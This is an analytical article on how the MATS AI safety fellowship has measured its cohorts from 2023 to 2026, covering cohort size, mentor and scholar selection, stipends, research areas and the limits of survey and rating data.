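# How the MATS program has measured its cohorts since Winter 2023–24

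## The MATS program and the reports on its cohorts

MATS is a research fellowship that prepares people for careers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It takes participants in cohorts, matches them with experienced researchers as mentors, and has them carry out a research project over about ten weeks, mostly in Berkeley, California. In the older reports, MATS stands for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. In its call for the Autumn 2026 cohort, MATS describes itself as an educational research nonprofit working on the shortage of talent in AI alignment and security research, and offers participants $5,000 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. MATS called its participants "scholars" up to Summer 2025 and now calls them "fellows", though the role is the same.

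The program has a theory of change, an account of how its activities should lower the risk of catastrophe from AI. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues expect trained scholars to join existing organisations, found new ones or do independent research. Senior researchers have little time for newcomers, so MATS makes mentoring easier by providing funding, housing, offices, training and support staff. Mentors get help with their research, and the practice in supervising should make them better at it later.

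Two further assumptions shape how MATS chooses people. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues believe that a small number of very promising scholars account for most of the program's expected impact, and that funding and mentors' time limit how many people MATS can take. MATS would therefore rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. If the first assumption is right, the program's impact could rise or fall considerably without changing most of the published figures, which are averages or shares over a whole cohort.

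MATS selects and trains scholars for three qualities:

- Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist area of AI safety, with enough technical skill to do new research in it.
- Breadth is familiarity with the field's organisations and research agendas, a stock of useful ideas from other subjects, and the ability to review a literature.
- Taste is good judgment about research direction, such as which questions and hypotheses to pursue and when to drop a line of work.

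The Winter retrospective defines taste more broadly than the one from six months earlier. Its definition adds how to measure progress, how to present findings and how to balance risks such as speeding up AI capabilities. The change is small, but it matters because the Winter survey asked scholars to rate their own improvement in taste.

### From application to extension

MATS chooses mentors before scholars. For Winter 2023–24, prospective mentors filled in a form, MATS's executives chose among them, and each chosen mentor received a number of places for scholars. Mentors then set their own questions and tasks for applicants and picked their scholars. MATS uses the term "stream" for a mentor, or a team of mentors, and their scholars.

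This changed with the Summer 2026 cohort. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned set of statistical write-ups, it was the first cohort with a centralised review of applications. A language model screens the general applications, and language-model graders then score the remaining applicants' materials against set criteria. Applicants who pass both stages apply to particular streams, which rank them and still make the final decision.

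In Summer 2023, scholars trained remotely for about a month before starting research. They took the course Alignment 201, though about a quarter attended none of its discussion groups. MATS dropped the course for the next cohort and instead held discussions of AI safety strategy during the research phase. Only the stream of Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), kept a month of remote training, which served partly as a selection round.

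The research phase is the core of the program. For Winter 2024–25, MATS promised each scholar at least an hour a week with a mentor. About halfway through, scholars hand in a research plan setting out a threat model (how AI might cause the harm that motivates their work), a theory of change for countering that threat, and a project plan. The phase ends with a symposium where scholars present their results.

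Support staff work alongside the mentors, and their role has changed. In Summer 2023, the Scholar Support team coached scholars and did not share what it heard with anyone who evaluated them, because scholars might otherwise hide problems from the mentors who decided on their progress. Research managers took over from Winter 2023–24, with what MATS describes as a more proactive approach that includes weekly check-ins and structured reports to mentors. The ratings for "Scholar Support" in one retrospective and "Research Management" in the next are therefore for different services.

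After the research phase, scholars can apply for an extension phase to finish their projects with more independence. In 2023 and 2024, MATS admitted scholars to the extension based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plan grades, and whether they had won outside funding, usually from the grantmakers Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. Because the research plan grade was used for admission as well as to measure learning, scholars had a practical reason to write for the graders. The extension lasted 3.5 to 4 months in those years, and MATS now offers 6 to 12 months.

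MATS numbers its cohorts from the first program in Winter 2021–22 and adds ".1" for an extension phase, so 5.1 is the extension of 5.0. The dates below for 4.0 and 5.0 come from the two retrospectives. The dates for 7.0 come from a fundraising post by Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, and those for 8.0 come from MATS's call for applications.

| Cohort | Season | Research phase |
|---|---|---|
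| 4.0 | Summer 2023 | 10 July–1 September 2023 |
| 5.0 | Winter 2023–24 | 8 January–15 March 2024 |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | Summer 2024 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | 6 January–14 March 2025 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 16 June–22 August 2025 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | January–March 2026 |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | June–August 2026 |
| 11.0 | Autumn 2026 | 28 September–4 December 2026 |

MATS's website calls the cohort covered by the Winter 2023–24 retrospective "Winter 2024", and it lists Winter 2024–25 as "Winter 2025". Cohort 11.0 was the first autumn cohort, and with it MATS moved from two programs a year to three.

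### The reports in order of publication

The Summer 2023 retrospective is the baseline. Its six authors, including Kidd, wrote it during the extension phase, so within four months of the end of the research phase. They used surveys of scholars, mentors' ratings and staff records of meetings and attendance. Some survey questions covered few scholars; only 17 of the 60 compared the value of MATS with that of the summer they would otherwise have had. The authors thought it was too early to judge careers and announced a later report on alumni 6 to 12 months after the program.

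The Winter 2023–24 retrospective followed on 11 May 2024, eight weeks after its research phase ended. An account named utilistrutil posted it with eight co-authors, including all six from the summer. It has the widest range of data of any MATS report on a single cohort:

- surveys of scholars at the start and end of the program;
- mentors' evaluations of 56 of the 63 scholars;
- research plan grades, which MATS alumni gave;
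- audience scores for the final presentations;
- a survey of the mentors themselves.

Largely the same people wrote both retrospectives and repeated several questions, so these two cohorts can be compared more closely than any others in the series. However, neither report could include data on the jobs scholars later took.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) was published on 30 September 2024. Although it appeared after the Winter 2023–24 retrospective, it covers only the four cohorts before that one, from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023. MATS surveyed these alumni in early to mid 2024 and received responses from 72 people, or 46% of them. About two years had passed since the program for the earliest scholars, and little more than half a year for the latest. The analysis mostly pools their responses. A correction removes two people who were first counted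 as working on AI capabilities, because they had not finished the program before Winter 2023–24.

The only signed follow-up specifically on 5.0 scholars is MATS's retrospective on the Spring 2024 extension, which covers the 36 people who stayed on for 5.1 and includes employment figures from December 2024. It draws on a survey at the end of the extension with 16 responses, mostly from scholars working in London; a follow-up survey and interviews with 18 scholars; and conversations with staff. The follow-up is dated to about five months after the extension, but to three months in one passage. Its results cannot be taken to represent the whole 5.0 cohort, because the extension scholars had passed a second selection and half of them are missing from the follow-up.

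*MATS Mentor Selection*, online by 10 January 2025, explains how MATS chose mentors for the Winter 2024–25 program and divided places among them. Daniel Filan was the main author, and Kidd edited it. The data are applications from prospective mentors and the ratings that 12 outside advisors gave them, all from before the research phase began. The report does not cover how the scholars later fared.

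Even less has been published about the next two cohorts with reports of their own. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) came out less than three weeks after the Summer 2025 closing symposium and lists that cohort's projects, with a short abstract for each. MATS (2026) published a similar list for Winter 2026 after the symposium of 28 March, grouping the posters by research area. Both posts give the size of the cohort, but neither contains a survey, a mentor rating or any other evaluation.

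MATS appears to have published no full retrospective of any cohort from 6.0 to 10.0. It seems to have replaced long reports on single cohorts with shorter reports on single questions. For a recent report on what AI safety employers look for, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Individual scholars also publish accounts, such as beyarkay's *MATS 9 Retrospective & Advice* (May 2026), but each describes one person's experience.

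### The 2026 selection analysis

Most of the statistical evidence on the cohorts after 5.0 comes from *MATS fellow selection*, dated 10 May 2026. It consists of 31 analyses in four parts, written to help design the selection process for Autumn 2026. It is unsigned and is on a separate website from MATS's own.

Its contents suggest that it was written by someone inside MATS or with access to MATS's files. The analyses use application data from five cohorts (6.0 to 10.0), mentors' ratings of scholars in 6.0 to 9.0, and reviews of research plans, none of which MATS has released in this form. The title of one write-up, *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, refers to the score that MATS gives applicants as "our composite".

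Parts of the text also look machine-written. A note on a faulty application form ends with "Saved to project memory", and A8 gives "per memory" as the reason for its reading of a data field. *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* ends with a log of errors from the run. AI coding assistants often leave such traces. Most likely, someone with access to MATS's data had such an assistant do much of the analysis and writing, but it is not known who that person was or how thoroughly MATS staff checked the results.

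Two of the data sets follow scholars after the program. *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of alumni publications with 584 entries for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. Scholars from 2024 had had about two years to publish by then, while those from 9.0 had finished their research phase only weeks earlier. *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* uses a survey from the third quarter of 2025. It had 123 respondents from cohorts 1.0 to 8.1, and the analysis includes 106 of them. Participation was voluntary, and engaged and successful alumni are over-represented, according to the write-up. Members of the Summer 2025 cohort answered during their research phase or within weeks of its end, so their answers show little about careers.

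The written conclusions need checking against the tables. According to the C8 summary, alumni credited connections and a stronger résumé more often than new skills, but in the table above it, research and technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, against 30 for the résumé and 24 for connections. A headline in Part C states that application data explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the figures directly after it are 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0. Because of errors like these, the tables deserve more trust than the sentences around them, and a result reported only in this analysis has weaker backing than one from a signed MATS report, though the errors don't show that the underlying numbers are wrong.

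## Comparing cohort size, selection, mentors and research areas

Between Summer 2023 and Summer 2026, MATS doubled the size of its cohorts, while the number of applicants grew almost fivefold and the number of mentors more than sixfold. In the table below, the applicant numbers for 4.0 and 5.0 come from the two retrospectives. Those for 6.0 to 10.0 are completed applications and come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, a write-up in the 2026 selection analysis.

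| Cohort | Applicants | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (Summer 2023) | 461 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 5.0 (Winter 2023–24) | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| 6.0 (Summer 2024) | 1,184 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| 7.0 (Winter 2024–25) | 878 | 77 | about 40 | 1.9 |
| 8.0 (Summer 2025) | 1,454 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| 9.0 (Winter 2026) | 1,296 | 87 | over 50 | 1.7 or less |
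| 10.0 (Summer 2026) | 2,210 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |
| 11.0 (Autumn 2026) | no figure | no figure | no figure | – |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. The scholar and mentor numbers for 6.0 come from *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, MATS's profile of one scholar, which includes a paragraph about the cohort. For 7.0, MATS's website gives approximately 80 scholars, but MATS's report on mentor selection gives 77. The 8.0 figures come from MATS's *Summer 2025*. The 10.0 figures are plans, because MATS published *Summer 2026* before that program began. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes the streams of 11.0 but gives no totals.

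The increase from 429 applicants to 1,184 coincides with a change of source, so a different way of counting could explain part of it. Most of the increase is probably real, because MATS mentioned 1,331 applicants in the discussion below the Winter 2023–24 retrospective. The share of applicants at doctoral level drops from 28% in 9.0 to 8% in 10.0, but the 10.0 percentages add up to only 75%, so missing answers may account for the drop.

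### Why the mentor counts are hard to compare

The fall from 4.0 scholars per mentor to 1.2 partly reflects how mentors now work together, so not all of it is an improvement in supervision. Many mentors in 10.0 belonged to the "megastream", a coalition of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations who share one application. At the start of the program, dozens of researchers pitch projects. Each project then gets a primary mentor, and some also get co-mentors who attend meetings as needed. If three people mentor two scholars together, the ratio is 0.7, even though neither scholar has a mentor to themselves.

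The 5.0 figures have a smaller version of the problem. Rocket and colleagues count 20 mentors in the summary of the Winter retrospective but name 23 further down. They do not explain the difference, which may come from people who mentored as a team.

The ratio of scholars to mentors fell from 2.3 in 6.0 to 1.9 in 7.0, but the median scholar shared a mentor with one other scholar in 6.0 and with two in 7.0, according to MATS. This can happen because a few mentors with large groups supervise many of the scholars. MATS also counted co-mentors as one mentor when calculating these medians, which it may not have done in the totals.

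Hours of contact would be a better measure, and they show no comparable change. In the Summer 2023 retrospective, Rocket and colleagues wrote that mentors often had only one or two hours a week for technical discussion. For Summer 2026, MATS told scholars to expect at least one hour a week.

### Acceptance rates

Both retrospectives report a 15% acceptance rate, but the Summer 2023 rate is for entry to the training phase and the Winter 2023–24 rate is for the research phase. In Summer, 69 of 461 applicants (15%) entered training. Two mentors made a further selection after training, and 60 people (13% of applicants) reached the research phase. In Winter, 63 scholars (15% of applicants) were in the research phase. Nanda had admitted 30 people to a training phase that winter and kept 10 of them. Adding the other 20 gives 83 people, or 19% of applicants. Winter was slightly easier to get into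 than Summer on either definition.

For later cohorts, dividing the number of scholars by the number of completed applications gives about 8% in 6.0, 9% in 7.0, 7% in 8.0 and 9.0, and 5% in 10.0. In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, 117 applicants to 9.0 appear to have received offers, although only 87 people took part. Counting offers instead of participants would raise the 9.0 rate from 7% to at least 9%.

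A lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a stronger cohort, because applying has become easier. In Winter 2023–24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open research problem, and Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that demanding tasks would put off some promising people. For Autumn 2026, MATS advertised a one-to-two-hour application. Some of the people it now rejects probably wouldn't have finished an application in 2023. Rates also vary between mentors in the same cohort, and in 5.0 they ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

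### How MATS chooses mentors and allots places

When MATS's executives chose mentors in 2023, they asked how much each candidate's research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, how much research and mentoring experience the candidate had, and what the candidate would do without MATS. They also considered the effect on the field as a whole. MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers at the time, so a cohort of 60 could shift the field towards its mentors' research areas. The executives therefore tried to build a portfolio of different research bets, so each mentor's value depended on who else was chosen.

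MATS did not have enough money in Winter 2023–24 to give mentors all the scholars they wanted. The executives gave each place to the mentor they thought would make the most valuable use of one more scholar, up to the maximum that mentor had set. An experienced mentor might receive four scholars before a newcomer received one, but the newcomer could receive one before the experienced mentor received an eighth. The retrospective contains no scores or cut-offs for these decisions, so outsiders cannot check them.

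For Winter 2024–25, MATS handed much of this judgment to an advisory board. The 87 prospective mentors had asked for 223 scholars, and MATS planned to take 80. It listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and got the 12 who were available. Each advisor rated prospective mentors from 1 to 10, mostly in the advisor's own research area, and could recommend a minimum and an ideal number of scholars for each. The median prospective mentor had four reviews.

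MATS generally accepted mentor applicants with an average rating of 7 or more, and chose among those between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse. The number of scholars it offered each mentor depended on the advisors' ratings and recommendations and, for returning mentors, on feedback from scholars and research managers. Staff made exceptions, admitting one very prominent researcher who came forward after they had expected to finish and turning to the waiting list when some mentors took fewer scholars than offered. The cohort was three short of its target.

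MATS calls this arrangement a "chain of trust", in which it selects advisors, who select mentors, who select scholars. A reader objected that nobody could judge such a chain from statistics about anonymous advisors. MATS replied that anonymity protected honest ratings, as in peer review, but later named ten of the twelve advisors. Three of them, Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey, had been MATS mentors in 2023. MATS disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves, but this does not correct for any preference the advisors share for their own kind of research. MATS cited possible bias in its sample of advisors as one reason for choosing some lower-rated applicants.

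The process favoured some fields over others. MATS accepted 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control (supervising AI systems and limiting the harm an uncooperative one could do), but only 7 of 24 in interpretability. It planned to use nearly the same process for Summer 2025, when 115 prospective mentors applied and 57 took part.

### The stipend cut

Money also limited the number of scholars in 5.0, and MATS responded by lowering the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, or $4,800 a month. It based the decision on a survey in which alumni gave the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month ($13.50 an hour), or $3,486 a month excluding the 35% who would have come without a stipend. 85% of respondents would have accepted the new rate.

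The survey of alumni could not reach anyone who had stayed out of the program because $40 an hour was too little, and those people mattered most for the decision. Alumni also already knew how much the program had helped them. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they had heard of one person whom the lower stipend deterred from applying. The number of applicants fell by 7% from Summer to Winter, but the cohorts differed in too many ways to attribute the drop to the stipend.

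MATS estimates that the stipend cut paid for about 18 extra scholars, which seems slightly high. The money that pays 63 scholars $30 an hour would pay 47 scholars $40 an hour, a difference of 16, and housing and office costs for the extra scholars would reduce that difference further. MATS may have included other stipends in its calculation, such as those for Nanda's trainees.

The saving has not lasted, although a later survey of alumni still found that 30% would have taken part for nothing. MATS paid $5,000 a month in Autumn 2026 and offers $6,400 a month for Winter 2027, which is again $40 an hour for a 40-hour week, before adjusting for inflation.

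### Research areas

MATS has described its cohorts' research in at least five different units. The table shows the main shares, with dashes where no comparable figure exists.

| Cohort | Unit | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Final projects | about 20%, mechanistic only | – | about 33% | – |
| 5.0 | Talks | 52% | – | – | – |
| 5.0 | Scholars' research | 44% | 17% | 18% | – |
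| 6.0 | Scholars' research, planned | 35% | 27% | 17% | – |
| 7.0 | Scholars, by mentor's track | 23% | 31% | 22% | 10% |
| 9.0 | Posters | 31% | 24% | 11% | 15% |

Evaluations test what AI systems can do or tend to do, and the 4.0 and 5.0 figures for them include demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of interpretability, try to work out the exact computations inside a network. This branch featured in 37% of the talks in 5.0, compared with about a fifth of the projects in 4.0, and MATS decided that the 5.0 share was too high.

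The two interpretability figures for 5.0, 52% of talks and 44% of research, use different units. They are compatible because a talk can feature interpretability without it being the scholar's main subject. The most useful comparison is between the rows based on scholars, where interpretability's share was 44% in 5.0, a planned 35% in 6.0 and 23% in 7.0. This large fall fits what MATS said it would do, though the 7.0 figure classifies scholars by their mentor's field, not their own project.

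The 9.0 figure does not show that interpretability recovered. MATS listed 54 posters from 87 scholars, and the figure counts a poster by one person as much as a poster by four. The category had also broadened to include work on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, which could equally count as oversight.

Research areas can't be compared in the same way from MATS 10.0 onward. The tracks in that cohort's application were Empirical, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory and Compute Infrastructure. Interpretability, evaluations and control now largely fall under "Empirical", so track sizes no longer show how much interpretability research MATS supports.

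### Governance and the newer tracks

The early cohorts did little governance work, and in its retrospective MATS described its past focus as technical to the exclusion of governance. Akash, a reader who works on AI policy, argued in a comment on the retrospective that this was a choice, because MATS selects both mentors and scholars and so shapes their interests. Akash cited the ERA fellowship, another training program, where two thirds of the fellows were to work on governance, and thought MATS should consider moving closer to that balance.

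Kidd replied that willing mentors were scarce. MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for Summer 2023, and only one was interested. A second attempt for the winter had little success. For the two cohorts after that, MATS contacted 25 people and received seven further expressions of interest. Kidd suggested that other fellowships were already using much of the available talent, and that some governance researchers might not want to be associated with the alignment community in Berkeley.

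The record of refusals supports Kidd's explanation for 2023. The explanation fits the cohort that began in January 2025 less well. For that cohort, 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy, and MATS accepted six. Those six made up 16% of the mentors but received eight scholars, or 10% of the cohort. By then there were more applicants than places, and selection limited the number of mentors. The advisors may have had good reasons to rate the other nine lower.

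Governance has grown since then, with 8 of the 54 posters in MATS 9.0. Security had another four, including a study of an autonomous AI agent in hacking competitions. Autumn 2026 had seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. The last two were new. Biosecurity projects included physical defences against engineered pathogens and estimates of how much AI helps people make biological weapons. The size of the shift between research areas is unclear without scholar numbers for each track.

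### From stream review to central review

MATS has also changed how it reviews scholars' applications. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, each stream still reviewed its own applicants in 7.0 and 8.0, and MATS added some central review in 9.0, one cohort before the full change. Central review may have started earlier, because other write-ups use central review scores for 8.0, but someone may have added those scores later.

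In MATS 10.0, language-model graders gave each applicant to the empirical track a composite score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Technical execution was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The graders also adjusted the research score for relevance, counting experience directly related to the chosen streams in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%. An applicant with top research skills but only distant experience could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum total score. The roughly 600 applicants with the highest scores went on to the streams, and MATS made about 120 offers.

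### What the selection tests predict

Before the composite score, MATS relied on CodeSignal, a commercial test of general programming ability. MATS first used it in Winter 2023–24, when it could afford to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. Of accepted scholars, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and later wished for applicants with more programming experience.

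In the selection analysis for later cohorts, AUC (area under the curve) measures how well CodeSignal scores predicted admission. It is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. CodeSignal's AUC was 0.71 in MATS 7.0, 0.70 in 8.0 and 0.78 in 9.0. Reviewers could see the scores when they made their decisions, so these figures partly reflect MATS's own procedure.

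CodeSignal scores did not predict how mentors rated scholars during the program. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relationship, was −0.11 in MATS 7.0, −0.18 in 8.0 and 0.02 in 9.0. The analysis treats this as strong evidence against the test and recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

That goes further than the data allow. Only 57 to 71 scholars per cohort had both a test score and a rating, and all of them had already been through selection. Someone with a mediocre programming score usually needed other strengths to get in, which can hide or even reverse a real benefit of programming skill. Consistent with this, programming scores correlated negatively with ratings for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as one would expect if MATS had admitted weaker programmers partly for their commitment. The figures suggest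 that a higher CodeSignal score is of little use for choosing among people good enough to be admitted, but they cannot show what would happen if MATS stopped testing and admitted people who program badly.

Application data as a whole did somewhat better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that a statistical model using the available data explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The model for 7.0 had fewer predictors, and adding predictors to any model increases the variance it explains in the data it was fitted to, so the increase after 7.0 does not show that applications became more informative. The write-up lists nine predictors for 8.0 and 9.0. Nine columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about 14% of the variance among the 67 scholars in the 8.0 model and 17% among the 55 in the 9.0 model. The real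 predictive value is therefore probably well below the published percentages, at least for telling admitted scholars apart.

There is little evidence yet on whether central review by language models selects better scholars. The composite score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which applicants at least one stream would rank, but most applicants with low scores never reached the streams. Among all applicants who did reach them, the AUC was 0.68, according to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. The composite had almost no correlation (0.05) with results on a separate work test designed by Anthropic, but the 87 applicants who took it had also already passed the earlier stages.

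*Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* applies part of the new method to older applications. A language model sorted applicants' skills into three levels of experience, and the number of skills at each level explained about 5% of the variance in mentors' ratings in 8.0 and 6% in 9.0. Central review scores in the style of 9.0 explained 16% and 18% for the same scholars. The comparison is unfair to the new method because it leaves out the detailed scores that graders produced in 10.0. A proper test needs mentors' ratings of the 10.0 scholars, but the selection analysis dates from before those scholars started.

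## Judging what scholars gained during the program

MATS measures scholars in several ways during a program. One is mentors' ratings, which the selection analysis uses to judge MATS's admissions tests. Most of the published results are in the two retrospectives.

| Measure | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars' likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9/10 | 9.2/10 | Yes |
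| Scholars' rating of their mentor | 8.0/10 | 8.1/10 | Probably |
| Breadth of knowledge, self-rated | +1.75 | +1.93 | Yes, with a caveat |
| Technical skill, self-rated | 7.2/10 | +1.53 | No |
| Research taste, self-rated | 6.9/10 | +1.35 | No |
| Theory of change, self-rated | 5.9/10 | +1.25 | No |
| New professional contacts (median) | +4.5 | +5 | Yes |
| Mentors' support for further research | 8.1/10 | 8.1/10 | No |
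| Research plan | mean 74/100 | median 76/100 | Roughly |
| Final talk | 86/100 | 86/100 | Roughly |
| Value of support staff (mean) | $3,705 | $1,711 | Different service |
| Value of support staff (median) | $750 | $1,000 | Different service |

### Satisfaction

At the end of both programs, scholars were asked "how likely are you to recommend MATS to a friend or colleague?" and answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The retrospectives give the average answer and a net promoter score, which many businesses use. The score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below.

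Suppose ten scholars answer 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7 and 5. Six (60%) give a 9 or 10 and one (10%) gives a 6 or less, so the net promoter score is +50. The average is 8.4. If two of the 9s were 8s, the average would fall only to 8.2, but the net promoter score would fall to +30.

The actual score rose from +69 in Summer 2023 to +74 in Winter 2023–24. A score of +74 means that at least 74% of respondents answered 9 or 10 and at most 13% answered 6 or below. In a cohort of about 60, three people moving from 8 to 9 would account for the whole increase.

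Mentors gave MATS an average of 8.2 in the winter, and their net promoter score was +37. With about 20 mentors, each answer accounts for around five points of the net promoter score. One mentor answered 2, which Rocket and colleagues attributed to circumstances unrelated to the quality of the program. The summer report's score of 38 measures how strongly mentors wanted their scholars' research to continue, so the two scores aren't comparable.

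High satisfaction doesn't prove that scholars learned much, especially in a program with free housing and good company. But scholars did criticise parts of the program. The Alignment 201 course had a net promoter score of −18 in Summer 2023, despite an average rating of 6.8. When strategy discussions replaced the course, 57% of scholars wanted fewer of them, and MATS decided to make them opt-in.

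### Scholars' ratings of their own skills

MATS measured breadth by having scholars in both cohorts rate their understanding of the major alignment organisations' research agendas at the start and end of the research phase. A 10 meant they could talk to a researcher at any of these organisations and come across as fluent in its agenda. Ratings rose by an average of 1.75 points in the summer cohort and 1.93 in the winter cohort.

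Both cohorts answered the same question, but they gave their first ratings at different points in their training. In Summer 2023, scholars gave their first rating just after Alignment 201, a course meant to broaden their knowledge. In the winter, the discussions that replaced the course took place between the two ratings, so the winter gain includes learning that in the summer had mostly happened before the first rating. This difference in timing could easily account for a difference of 0.18.

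A few scholars rated themselves lower at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggested that these scholars had either rated themselves inconsistently, since they could not see their earlier answers, or realised how much they did not know. A former scholar suggested in the comments that MATS had made them concentrate on a few areas, and that their overview of the field may really have got worse.

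The Summer 2023 and Winter 2023–24 figures for technical skill measure different things. MATS didn't ask the summer scholars about their skill at the start, so at the end it asked how much they had improved compared with the summer they would otherwise have had, from 1 (no improvement) to 10 (significant improvement). The average was 7.2. The winter scholars rated their skill at the start and end on a scale where 1 was a complete novice, 5 an average researcher in the field and 10 world class. Their average rating rose by 1.53.

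A scholar might go from 5 to 7 at MATS but would have reached 6.5 by studying at home. The winter method gives a gain of 2 points, although MATS added only half a point. With the summer method, scholars rate that difference directly, but they have to guess how much they would have learned that summer without MATS, and the scale has no fixed units. The questions on research taste and theory of change have the same problem, because MATS changed them in the same way.

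Scholars also estimated how many professionals in the field they could ask for advice. The median increase was 4.5 in the summer and 5 in the winter. One summer scholar went from 0 to 999, explaining that they now felt able to message anyone. MATS left that answer out of its charts, where it would have raised the average for a cohort of 60 by almost 17.

### Mentors' ratings and forecasts

In Summer 2023, mentors rated their scholars at 7.0 on average for technical depth, 6.7 for breadth and 7.1 for research taste. In Winter 2023–24, the averages were 7.4, 6.9 and 7.2, with 7.0 for theory of change. Mentors gave the winter ratings halfway through the program, and neither retrospective has an earlier rating for comparison. The ratings therefore describe how good the scholars were, which depends heavily on selection, rather than how much they improved.

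Even the small rise in taste is doubtful, because the scales differed. A scholar who could typically find and pursue fruitful research directions independently was a 7 on the summer scale but an 8 on the scale that scholars, and apparently mentors, used in the winter. The summer average was just above the score for that description, and the winter average was below it.

MATS also changed the question behind the two scores of 8.1 for further research. In the summer, a 5 meant the mentor was undecided about whether the research should continue. In the winter, the question was whether the scholar should receive further support, and a 5 meant a moderate preference for the scholar to continue.

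The summer report's summary highlighted that mentors gave 94% of scholars at least a 7 on this question. A reader, Vaniver, objected that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores. One mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to scholars they were excited about, and had felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Both could be right about different mentors, so the same score may not mean the same thing from each mentor.

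Ratings of scholars' motivation show how much this could matter. Summer 2023 mentors gave an average of 8.9 for how strongly their scholars wanted good outcomes from AI. The winter retrospective leaves this rating out, but Kidd and MATS gave some figures in the discussion below it. The median was 8, and the average was 7.3 from mentors at the companies building the largest AI models and 8.0 from the other mentors. MATS thought the company mentors were probably both stricter judges and more likely to have less committed scholars, but the ratings can't separate these two explanations. Both winter averages are well below 8.9, so motivation may have fallen between the cohorts, or the new mentors may have been stricter.

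In the winter, mentors also made forecasts for 56 of the 63 scholars. They marked the outcomes they thought each scholar "could achieve in the next year if they wanted to":

- 43 scholars (77%) could write a paper as first author at a top conference.
- 23 (41%) could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI lab.
- 9 (16%) could found a new AI safety research organisation.

The mentors judged what scholars could do, not how many would try, so a scholar who never applies to a lab cannot prove the mentor wrong. The mentors also had some reason to be generous, because they had chosen these scholars and their endorsements helped decide who got into the extension phase. MATS did not report any such forecasts for the summer, so we cannot tell whether the mentors' forecasts changed over time.

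### Research plans and talks

Graded work comes closer to an outside assessment. One member of the MATS team and seven alumni graded the summer research plans, and ten alumni graded the winter ones. The median winter scores were 15 out of 20 for the threat model, 32 out of 40 for the theory of change, 32 out of 40 for the planned activities, and 76 out of 100 overall. The mean summer score was 74, and the two-point difference could be due entirely to comparing a mean with a median.

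The grades depend on effort as well as ability. In Summer 2023, some scholars neglected the plan because they did not want to join the extension or already had funding for it. Some mentors told their scholars to put research first. A strong researcher could therefore receive a low grade.

The audience graded the final talks out of 100, with 50 points for what the scholar did, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. Both cohorts scored 86. In the winter, talks got 15 evaluations on average and at least four each. The audience included other scholars, alumni and MATS staff, who had reasons to grade generously. MATS graded nothing comparable at the start of either program, so neither the plans nor the talks can be used to measure improvement.

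### Career obstacles

At the start and end of each program, scholars marked the obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety research. Most became less common in both cohorts. In the winter, the obstacles that declined most were mentorship, collaborators, experience with a particular research agenda, and writing grant proposals.

The share of scholars who named their publication record as an obstacle rose during the summer program, to 75% at the end. It fell during the winter program, but at over 60%, publication record was still the most common obstacle. Rocket and colleagues think winter scholars chose publishable projects more deliberately. The share who named software engineering experience also rose in the summer and fell in the winter, but by so little that they think chance could explain the difference.

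Funding, by contrast, became a less common obstacle during the summer program and a more common one during the winter program, when it rose to second place. MATS suggests the winter rise occurred because fewer mentors hired their scholars straight after the program. Scholars had also just received a grant when they answered the first survey, so they were probably not thinking about money.

An increase may mean that scholars discovered a problem they already had, rather than that the program failed. A decrease is also ambiguous, since a scholar who gives up on a research career in industry may stop worrying about coding interviews.

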